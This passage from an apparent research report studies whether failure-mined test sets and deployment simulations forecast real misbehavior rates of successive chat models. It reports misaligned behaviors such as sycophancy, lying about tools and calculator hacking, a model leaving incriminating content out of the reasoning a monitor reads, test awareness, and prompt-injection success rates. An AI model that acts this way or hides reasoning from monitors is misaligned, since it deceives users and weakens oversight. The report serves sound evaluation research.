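The fitted line then gives a predicted real rate for GPT-5.4 from its score. The line has two parameters, α and β, fitted to only three models. The relationship between scores and real rates is also loose. GPT-5.2 failed fewer of the harassment prompts than GPT-5 did, 19.0% against 24.1%, but it produced more harassment in real use, 56.0 cases per 100,000 replies against 32.0.

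The next table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened. It includes the simplest forecast, that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. Figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | No change from GPT-5.2 | Mined-set forecast | Simulation forecast | Real GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
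| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer to the deployment rate than the mined set was in six of the nine categories. The mined set's largest errors were in the two categories where GPT-5.4 had a perfect score. In those, the mined set underestimated the rate of non-violent wrongdoing about 16-fold and of extremism more than 40-fold.

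Across these nine categories, assuming no change from the previous model's rate gave a smaller median error than running either test. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.4 for no change, 1.5 for the simulation and 1.9 for the mined set.

Over all 20 categories, the simulation and the no-change forecast both had a median error of about 1.5-fold. The simulation scored better on 11 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because of a few large misses such as calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real rates, but sexual content is always far more common than extremism, and any forecast that reflected this would correlate well.

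Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of these, but in only 3 of the 9 stable categories. Large changes matter most to a developer, but the team could identify those categories only after the release, and a no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5-fold on all of them.

### Preregistration and later corrections

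The team preregistered its GPT-5.4 forecasts and the rules for scoring them on March 6, 2026, before the model was released and any outcomes could be seen. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates used for scoring.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors. One was in the code for the mined set's forecasts, and correcting it made the mined set look better. The other was a typo that put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and correcting it helped the no-change forecast.

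A secondary statistical test compares the simulation with the mined set. It calculates how often the simulation would win by at least this much if each method were equally likely to win in every category. Of the 512 possible combinations of winners across nine categories, 24 (4.7%) are at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed result. The figure was 13% with the March 6 forecasts and 0.6% with the April 20 forecasts. The final figure is just under the usual 5% threshold, but the team says not to treat it as confirmatory because the corrections came after the team had seen the results.

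The forecasts OpenAI published before GPT-5.4's release got the direction of change right in only four of nine categories, judged by the real rates in the later study. These forecasts were simulated rates for GPT-5.4, listed in its safety document next to rates for GPT-5.2. The rate for hate, for example, was forecast to fall from about 27 to 20 per 100,000, but it more than doubled. The mined-set scores in the same document got the direction right in seven categories, as did the improved simulation. These two methods therefore tied on the only update with forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome. The improved simulation's lead comes from the two earlier updates, which the team analyzed in retrospect.

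OpenAI was testing its own method. It designed the simulation, chose the graders and holds the private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly. However, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, got useful but less accurate forecasts from public conversations. To its credit, the OpenAI team reported two corrections that weakened its case and said that its main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast, had no support.

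An independent check on later models would help, but OpenAI has not yet managed even an internal one. By July 2026, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates.

### The same models, scored again

The mined set's results also depend on when OpenAI computes them. In July 2026 OpenAI published new scores for the older models, and some were very different:

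| Failure rate on mined set | Published in March | Published in July |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.1 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 5.2% |

OpenAI explains that it tests the latest versions of older models, and that policies, graders and datasets change over time. It advises against comparing scores from different documents.

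The new scores weaken two of the most striking contrasts. GPT-5.4's apparent elimination of non-violent wrongdoing becomes a fall from 0.7% to zero, and GPT-5.2's improvement on sexual content involving minors shrinks from 90% to 38%. The mined set also now shows the wrong direction for a change it previously got right. On the set, failures involving minors fall from 5.2% for GPT-5.2 to 3.4% for GPT-5.4, but they rose in real use.

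The simulation is less exposed to this problem because its forecasts and the real outcomes go through the same fixed graders. If a grader consistently overcounts hate, both figures will be too high. This advantage comes from the study's design and is separate from any benefit of sampling ordinary conversations.

### Why the mined set and real use disagreed

Choosing prompts from past failures explains only some of the disagreement. The update from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is the clearest example. The mined set showed improvement in every category except extremism, and the simulation showed improvement in all nine. In real use, sexual content, violent wrongdoing and (very slightly) violence became more common, and both methods missed all three increases.

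The simulation used ordinary conversations, so it should have avoided these misses if failure mining had caused them. A change in what people asked for is a better explanation, at least for sexual content. In the forecast for GPT-5.2's release, which used conversations from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content at a simulated rate of 37.8 per 100,000. Its rate was apparently 100.3 in the simulation for the next update, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Changes to the simulation could account for part of that difference.

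The size of the improvement is better evidence of selection. Excluding extremism, the median fall from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 was 45% on the mined set, 30% in the simulation and 15% in real use. This is the pattern to expect if a developer has concentrated on known failures, or if the set contains many prompts that were hard for GPT-5.1 in particular.

Violent wrongdoing is the other category in which the simulation correctly predicted a large change and the mined set was wrong. GPT-5.1 failed more of the mined prompts than GPT-5 but misbehaved less in real use. This could happen if the model improved on common requests but got worse on difficult ones. However, the differences are small and may be noise. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's improvements over GPT-5.2 were statistically significant only for non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm, so the rise from 2.1% to 2.9% in violent wrongdoing is weak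 evidence of a real change.

Two other explanations are less likely. Regression to the mean should not favor the newer model, because both models wrote fresh replies to the same prompts. Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test, but the mined prompts come from real conversations. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all items in conventional evaluations.

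The study cannot separate the remaining mechanisms. OpenAI introduced the set before GPT-5, so its first prompts came from older models' failures. The study does not report which models contributed prompts later or whether OpenAI trained on these or similar prompts. Readers would need each prompt's origin, its use in training and its result for every model to distinguish targeted repair from the effect of a set aimed at one model.

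### Two other comparisons with live use

OpenAI has compared tests with live use on at least two other occasions, with mixed results. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, describes simulated conversations about self-harm, built around cases that existing models handled badly. In these simulations, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments with real users showed no increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

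The other comparison concerned sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI tested both models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could elicit a bad reply, and gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early live tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The fixed test therefore gave a good estimate of the change in live use, perhaps because its messages were closer to ordinary use and the improvement was very large.

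### Rare and severe failures

OpenAI still uses failure-mined prompts and recommends deployment simulation in addition to targeted tests. It says the simulation could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Like other random samples, a simulation will usually miss the rarest harms. Targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to provoke failures, can create dangerous situations directly.

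This is a good reason to keep such tests, and the study is not evidence against it, because all nine categories it compared were common enough to measure in ordinary traffic. If a failure is too rare to appear there, the developer has no deployment rate to compare with the test score, so it cannot check whether a better score means less harm.

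## Changes in users, tasks and conversations between deployments

A developer collects failures from conversations with the predecessor, but people will have different conversations with the successor. This gap between test data and later use is called distribution shift, and here it has three causes. The mix of users and tasks can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the start of a school year. Users can also ask for different things because the successor can do more. Finally, the saved conversations contain replies from the predecessor that the successor might never have given.

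A random sample of old conversations has these problems too, so they would remain even if the developer stopped selecting failures.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A model's overall failure rate is the sum, over all types of task, of the task's share of use times the failure rate on it. In this invented example, the successor fails half as often as the predecessor on both types:

| | Share of use before | Predecessor fails | Share of use after | Successor fails |
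|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 95% | 2% | 60% | 1% |
| Agent tasks | 5% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| All use | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 4.6% |

A test on the old mix would predict a failure rate of 1.45% for the successor. The real rate is 4.6%, more than three times as high, because people now use the model for harder work. If the developer knows the new shares, it can correct the forecast by reweighting the two types, but this doesn't work for a type of task that has no saved cases.

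Williams and colleagues list several things that can change the mix of conversations, including world events, new apps and new third-party tools. A change in privacy settings can also alter which conversations the developer may study, even if people use the model as before.

### Users who respond to the new model

In the example, people may have moved to agent tasks because the successor was better at them. Performative prediction is the formal study of models that change the data they later receive. For instance, a navigation app that sends every driver down an empty street soon makes that street busy.

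Let r(X → Y) be the failure rate when model X replies to conversations from model Y's deployment. Before release, a developer can estimate r(successor → predecessor), but it wants to know r(successor → successor). Collecting more of the predecessor's conversations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two rates.

OpenAI calls this kind of shift a major concern for deployment simulation, especially if users adapt to what a new model can do. Anthropic's staff adapted to Claude Mythos Preview by giving it harder tasks and checking on it less often.

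Some users adapt slowly to a new model. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates between 7 and 21 days after release, so a company that took three months to hand its bookkeeping to the model would not have affected those rates.

### Conversations the successor would not have had

Suppose a user tells the earlier model that an office costs $2,000 a month and asks for the yearly cost. The model answers $20,000. The user asks whether a budget of $22,000 will cover it, and the model says yes. The developer saves the conversation through the second question as a test case.

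The successor is given the saved history, relies on its figure of $20,000 and also answers yes, so it fails. In real use, it would have answered the first question correctly with $24,000 and the user would then have known that the budget was too small, so the saved history caused this failure.

A saved history can also hide a successor's failure. Suppose the user had written only "$2,000", and the predecessor had asked whether that was per week or per month. The user answered per month, and the predecessor then made its arithmetic mistake. A successor that never asks such questions can still pass this case, because the history already contains the answer. With a new user who left out the period, it would guess, sometimes wrongly.

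Anthropic has deliberately used borrowed histories by having newer models continue real conversations in which users had told older Claude models about problems such as suicidal thoughts. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic explains that a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. The test therefore measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, not how well it would handle the conversation from the beginning.

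A model can have one of these abilities without the other. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. But when another model played the user in new conversations, both scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better recovery to training that emphasized pushback, which users can find excessive. The 10% and 37% figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic had not selected conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

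In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's earlier replies affect its final reply. They gave five models tasks whose instructions arrived over several messages. They then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same and had the model write its final reply again.

On the tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became passes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 passes became failures (14.7%). The overall pass rate rose from 69% to 75%. A developer that had saved only the failures would have seen a fix rate of 51% without any change to the model, and would have missed the 195 new failures.

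The content of the replies seems to matter more than their length, because padding the replacements to the original length gave almost the same average result. Removing the history raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks.

Some of the reversals may be due to chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The experiment also removed a model's own replies instead of substituting another model's. The experiment is good evidence that histories matter, but it doesn't measure how much a predecessor's histories distort a successor's score.

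Conversation histories with good replies can distort scores too. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of function calling in conversations, supplies correct earlier replies and notes that models may imitate them, which inflates scores on later turns. *MultiVerse* (2025), a test of models that handle images and text, offers a simple check by scoring each model once with the supplied history and once with the history the model produces itself.

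### Changed conversations or an imperfect simulation?

Williams and colleagues tried to separate the effect of changed conversations from errors in the simulation itself. They had GPT-5.4 reply to two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's deployment and one from its own. This gives three rates to compare:

- r(5.4 → 5.2), the forecast
- r(5.4 → 5.4), a simulation using the conversations that GPT-5.4 really had
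- GPT-5.4's real failure rate

The difference between the first two shows the effect of changed conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same. The difference between the last two shows how far the simulation departs from the real product, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same. In symbols,

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)) × (r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2))

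The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. The first comparison also combines all three kinds of shift, because GPT-5.4's conversations had different users, requests and earlier replies.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The worst actual forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. If changed conversations explain at most a factor of 2.5, the simulation must have been wrong by a factor of at least 8.

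Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was sampling replies through different software from the system that served real users, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so differences in the setup around the model plausibly affected it more than they affected most other failures.

Changed conversations seem to have mattered more for the previous model, and not only for sexual content. The study's published rates allow a similar calculation for GPT-5.2, again per 100,000 replies:

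| Category | Forecast from GPT-5.1's conversations | Simulation with GPT-5.2's own conversations | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

Switching to GPT-5.2's own conversations removes most of the error for the first three categories, but most of it remains for harassment. In seven of the nine categories of disallowed content with published figures, changing the conversations moved the estimate by a larger factor than the remaining simulation error. This calculation is less reliable than the one for GPT-5.4, since the team may have altered the simulation between the two runs. Still, it suggests that a developer shouldn't assume changed conversations are a minor problem just because they were for GPT-5.4.

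Failure rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more within one deployment than from one model's deployment to the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A small difference between two models' real failure rates is therefore weak evidence that the newer model behaves differently, and a test set collected in one unusual week may not predict even the same model's failure rates a month later.

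Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations might have been better than their longer sampling periods. Their last GPT-5.2 conversations were from January 31, almost six weeks before the period in which they measured GPT-5.4. But a shorter sampling period covers less variety and is more affected by the season.

OpenAI's simulation had improved by July 2026, when its median error for GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. OpenAI now forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the old and new models, so that errors common to both cancel. This doesn't cancel the effect of using GPT-5.5's conversations, in which GPT-5.6 Sol has to continue from another model's earlier replies while GPT-5.5 continues from its own.

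### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. Researchers can use it to test how well much older conversations predict current failures.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure rates in these replies differed from those in real use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using the WildChat rates to pick the better of two models in a given category gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful to outside researchers without access to private data, but a developer choosing between two models would want a more accurate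 method.

Old conversations can still reveal new failures. Sheahan and Carroll found that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 was about as common on WildChat prompts as in real use, although the people who wrote those prompts had never used a model with this problem. The prompts only had to include ordinary requests that triggered it.

WildChat is a much worse guide to failures that involve tools or longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll put the mean error across all misalignment categories at only 3.6-fold, so a few very large errors may account for much of the 37-fold figure. Either way, the age of a test set matters less for simple chat than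 for agents, whose work has changed much more since 2023.

### Agents whose tools and files change

A saved agent session records what happened after the predecessor's actions. If the predecessor opened one file and the successor opens another, the transcript may not contain the second file.

OpenAI's tool simulator can fill such gaps. In its best setup, a judge model mistook simulated runs for real ones 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The simulator relies partly on the original session, which helps less when the new model takes a very different path, so it may be least reliable for the successors that differ most from their predecessors.

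Williams and colleagues obtained the 49.5% under favorable conditions. They used only sessions for which they had the complete code, and they improved the simulator's instructions over eight rounds. When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge, simulated runs passed as real 42% of the time. The lower rate could be due to either a better judge or a worse simulation.

A run can also look real but be wrong, for example when a simulated tool reports that it deleted a folder but the real system would have refused permission. The judge might find both outcomes believable. Comparing simulated and real failure rates is a better check. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's coding sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misaligned behavior were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more severe misbehavior than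 from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored staff using the model.

OpenAI also reduced the problem of testing a model on another model's histories. For GPT-5.5, it drew the sessions from both GPT-5.4 and a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5. Some histories therefore came from a model much like the one it was testing, used by people who already knew what that model could do. However, the users were all OpenAI employees, so the sessions are weaker evidence of how customers would use GPT-5.5.

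### Simulated users

Another way to avoid reusing an earlier model's conversation histories is to start a new conversation and have a language model play the user. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 on mental health, emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the tested model says, so the model's early replies can make the rest of the conversation safer or worse, which they can't do in a fixed transcript.

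The table compares the share of unsafe replies about self-harm on the fixed Production Benchmarks with the share in the conversations with simulated users.

| | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conversations | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Simulated users | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Both tests suggest that GPT-5.5 was worse, so the problem in the fixed test was probably not just an effect of old histories. Scores from the two tests are not directly comparable because the fixed test grades only the last reply, while the other grades all of the model's replies. In the second test, a conversation with one dangerous reply among 20 would count as 95% safe, even if that reply was the only one that mattered to the user.

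Tests with simulated users remove earlier models' replies but still select for difficult cases, because OpenAI instructs the simulated users to be adversarial in situations that those models handled badly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had worse results on self-harm in one such test, but not in experiments with real users.

Each model also has a different conversation, so part of any difference between two models comes from chance events early in the conversation. A developer needs several conversations per scenario to average this out. With fixed transcripts, both models at least answer the same message, which makes it easier to find out why one failed.

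### When to refresh or retire an old test set

A developer should refresh an evaluation set when it no longer covers the tasks people bring to the model, or when its saved tools and files no longer work. The developer should correct individual cases when its policies change, since a reply that broke last year's rules may be acceptable now.

Scores can also stop being informative. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which text from a website or document contains hidden instructions for an agent, because recent models nearly always passed. On one of them, Connectors, GPT-5.1 had scored 0.649, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the old attacks and scored 1.000. But the security company Gray Swan estimated that its own attacks would succeed against Sol 27% of the time if an attacker had 15 tries at each scenario.

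A test can become uninformative long before scores reach 100%. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3. On a newer version for clinicians, they scored 46.2 and 64.7. OpenAI believes the older test is approaching a noise ceiling, where differences between good models are mostly noise, and recommends the newer one for measuring progress.

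A retired evaluation set can still serve as a regression test if its cases describe harms that matter and its graders still work, but the developer shouldn't present a high score as evidence of how the model behaves in current use.

The main drawback of replacing a set is that scores from different years are no longer comparable. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its tests for hate and harassment because they overlapped, so nobody can extend the trend for either one. Even a test that keeps its name may change. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on Connectors in the April document and 1.000 in the July one, and readers can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

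Suppose model A scores 80% on an old set and model B scores 90%. On a new set, B scores 60% and its successor C scores 75%. The gains of 10 and 15 points cannot be added to show that C is 25 points better than A, because a point on one set does not represent the same improvement as a point on the other. The developer should run A, B and C on both sets while all three are available. If it has shut A down, it can still run C on the old set, but it cannot test A on the new one.

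## Designs that measure what a fix rate omits

A developer can keep its test set built from the predecessor's failures and still learn about new failures by also testing the successor on a random sample of cases the predecessor passed. If the developer knows how often the predecessor failed in real use, it can combine the two results into an estimate of the successor's overall failure rate.

### A two-part sample

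Suppose a developer draws 100,000 replies at random from the predecessor's deployment, grades them all and finds 1,000 failures. It then tests the successor on all 1,000 failures and on a random 1,000 of the 99,000 passes.

| | Cases | Tested | Cases each test stands for | Successor fails | Estimated failures in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
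| Predecessor passed | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 5 | 495 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 205 | 695 |

The fix rate is 80%, the new-failure rate is 0.5%, and the estimated overall failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.7%. The successor failed 10% of its test cases, but that rate is so high only because the developer chose old failures for half of them.

The estimate uses the same relation as before, with F and R now measured on samples:

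estimated e_new = e_old(1 − F) + (1 − e_old)R

If the developer tests n_f old failures and n_p old passes, the variance is approximately

e_old² × F(1 − F) ÷ n_f + (1 − e_old)² × R(1 − R) ÷ n_p

This leaves out the uncertainty in e_old, which is small here. In the example, the second term is about 300 times as large as the first, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the five new failures. The 95% confidence interval for R runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. That puts the successor's overall rate between about 0.4% and 1.4%, so the developer can't yet say that the successor is better.

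Testing more old failures would hardly help. The most efficient split between old failures and old passes gives each group a number of tests proportional to its share of real use times the standard deviation of its results. With 2,000 tests, that means about 110 old failures and 1,890 old passes.

Each case's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection. A pass with a 1 in 99 chance of entering the test stands for 99 passes. This weighting works only if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

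User reports don't meet this condition, because nobody knows how likely a user is to report a given failure. If users never report a certain type of failure, weighting the reported cases can't make up for the missing ones.

A developer can estimate the overall failure rate as well as the fix rate if it has a full log of the period its reports came from. Suppose the log holds 100,000 replies and users reported 50 of them as failures. The developer tests all 50, plus a random sample of the other 99,950, which include any failures that nobody reported. Every reply then has a known chance of selection. The 50 reported replies show whether known problems persist, and the random sample provides most of the information about the overall failure rate.

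Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for improving deployment simulation. The developer would sample more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct for this in the estimate. For example, if it samples risky conversations at ten times the usual rate, each one gets a tenth of the usual weight.

### The parallel with case-control studies

Medical researchers use a similar design for rare diseases. If they followed 10,000 healthy people for years, they might see only a handful of cases of a rare cancer. In a case-control study, they instead start with people who have the disease, find comparable people who don't, and compare the two groups' pasts.

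Suppose 80 of 100 patients with the cancer smoked, compared with 40 of 100 people without it. The odds of having smoked are 80 to 20 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second, so the odds ratio is 6. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so smokers are about six times as likely as nonsmokers to get it.

The study can't show how likely a smoker is to get the cancer, because the researchers chose to recruit participants so that half of them had it. A smoker's risk is about 0.2% if the cancer affects 1 in 1,000 people, and about 2% if it affects 1 in 100. The researchers need outside data, such as a cancer registry, to know how common the cancer is.

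A test made of 500 old failures and 500 old passes has the same limitation. Suppose the successor fails 100 of the old failures and 5 of the old passes, so F is 80% and R is 1%. The same results can mean an improvement or a decline, depending on how often the predecessor failed in real use. If it failed 10% of the time, the successor fails 2.9% of the time, a large improvement. If it failed 1% of the time, the successor fails 1.19% of the time, which is worse.

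The two groups also have to come from the same population. If a developer collects failures from long agent sessions and passes from short questions, its value of R will be weak evidence of how often the successor breaks agent tasks that used to work.

### How many old passes to test

If the predecessor fails 1% of cases and the successor fixes 80% of those failures, new failures cancel the gain when R, the share of old passes that the successor fails, reaches about 0.81%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no new failures in n old passes is (1 − 0.0081)^n, which drops to 5% at about 370 cases. Finding no new failures in 370 old passes therefore rules out the break-even rate with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates the number of cases needed as n = 3 ÷ R.

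Requiring no new failures is strict. A successor with an R of 0.4% would be a real improvement but would have only a 23% chance of getting through 370 cases without a new failure. The developer can instead test about 2,400 old passes and accept up to 12 new failures. This test rules out the break-even rate with the same confidence and gives that successor about an 82% chance of passing.

| Predecessor's failure rate | Break-even R | Old passes needed with no new failures | Old passes needed with up to 12 new failures |
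|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.81% | 370 | 2,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 3,700 | 24,000 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 0.008% | 37,500 | 240,000 |

These numbers are correct only if the true fix rate F is 80%. If that 80% was estimated from 50 saved cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 90%. At 66%, the break-even R is 0.67%, and the developer needs about 450 old passes instead of 370.

They also assume an accurate grader. A grader that wrongly fails 1 in 1,000 good replies would produce about 37 false failures in 37,500 cases, so people would need to check every apparent new failure.

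Finally, the calculation counts all failures as equally bad. If a typical new failure does ten times as much harm as an old one, the break-even R is a tenth as high, and the developer needs about ten times as many cases.

### Running both models on the same ordinary tasks

A developer with enough resources can skip the weighting and run both models on one large sample of ordinary work. OpenAI did this when it simulated GPT-6 Astra as an internal coding agent. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 tasks, and a monitor flagged severe misbehavior 73 times for Sol (0.135% of tasks) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%).

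These totals don't determine the fix rate. If each flag was on a different task, Astra could have fixed as few as 39 of Sol's 73 failures and added none, or fixed all 73 and added 34 new ones. Astra has 39 fewer failures in either case. Even in the second case, which has the most statistical noise, that difference is about 3.8 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A change in detection is harder to rule out. The monitor judged misbehavior from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Astra also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

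The sample was also drawn only from tasks that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct, so the result doesn't cover other tasks.

### Dividing a score by ten

OpenAI's fairness test looks for gender stereotypes. A user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and asks for something like a fairy tale. GPT-4o then rates whether the replies differ in harmful ways between typically male and female names. OpenAI applies the much simpler correction mentioned earlier, dividing each score by ten because the prompts are unusually difficult.

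OpenAI reports a corrected score of 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, a difference it considers within the margin of error. Dividing both scores by ten changes the estimated level of bias but not which model looks better. The estimate is right only if each model is ten times as biased on these prompts as in ordinary use.

The Production Benchmarks show how much such a ratio can change. Williams and colleagues published both the benchmark failure rates and the real ones, so it is possible to calculate the divisor that would have been correct for each model:

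| Model | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 750 | 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 420 | 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 340 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 330 | 150 |

A developer that kept using GPT-5's divisor for hate would have estimated GPT-5.2's real rate at about 2 per 100,000 replies, but it was 17.8. The fairness test covers a different problem, and its divisor may be more stable. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure each new model's bias in ordinary conversations, which would make the divisor unnecessary.

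### Mining failures from both models

Instead of sampling old passes, a developer can search for the successor's failures too and run the predecessor on them. Let G be the reverse fix rate, the share of the successor's failures on which the predecessor passes. The failures that the two models share are the same cases whichever model the developer starts from, so

e_old(1 − F) = e_new(1 − G)

and therefore

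e_new ÷ e_old = (1 − F) ÷ (1 − G)

In the report's first example, the successor fixed 80% of the predecessor's failures, but the predecessor passed 475 of the successor's 575 failures, so G was 82.6%. The ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.174, or 1.15, which matches the 15% rise in failures. The developer can calculate this ratio without knowing either model's failure rate.

The ratio also corrects for chance. Suppose the two models fail a prompt with probabilities p and q. The chance that the developer saves the prompt after one model fails and then sees the other fail is p × q in both directions. Adding up over all prompts gives

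(1 − F) ÷ (1 − G) = (Σpq ÷ Σp) ÷ (Σpq ÷ Σq) = Σq ÷ Σp

This is the ratio of the two failure rates. If a developer compared a model with an identical copy of itself, F and G might both be 82%, but the ratio would correctly be 1.

The weakness of this design is that its results depend on how each search is run. Comparing the number of failures each search finds requires the same number of prompts, the same graders and equally skilled attackers. A year of complaints about the predecessor isn't comparable to two weeks of testing the successor. The ratio is less sensitive to unequal effort because it uses proportions instead of counts, but each search still has to find failures the two models share as easily as failures only one of them has.

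A monitor built around the predecessor's mistakes will probably detect shared failures more reliably than new ones. In the same example, suppose the search finds 90% of the 100 failures the successor shares with the predecessor but only 45% of the successor's 475 new ones. G then appears to be about 70%, and the estimated ratio is 0.68. The developer would conclude that failures had fallen by about a third when they had risen by 15%.

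The ratio is also noisy when the models share few failures. With 50 failures from each model and fix rates near 80% in both directions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is more than double the estimate. With 500 from each, it is still about 30% above the estimate.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

All these designs count failures that a grader can recognize. A new kind of failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, or may appear without anyone noticing.

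Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior could be in GPT-5.4's real conversations without their audit finding it. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. A kind with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds this common, the chance that the audit would miss at least one of them is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds.

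The threshold assumes perfect recall. If the audit detected only half of all occurrences and ten detections were still required, the threshold would double to about 5.7 per 100,000. If the audit couldn't detect a certain kind of misbehavior at all, the calculation would set no limit on its rate. Even a rate just below the original threshold would mean more than 28,000 bad replies in every billion.

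The threshold also applies to each kind separately. Ten kinds that each occur in 2 of every 100,000 replies could all go undetected, although together they would affect 20.

Good–Turing estimation addresses the combined rate. It is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains, it assigns unseen events a probability proportional to the number of events seen exactly once:

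chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (cases seen)

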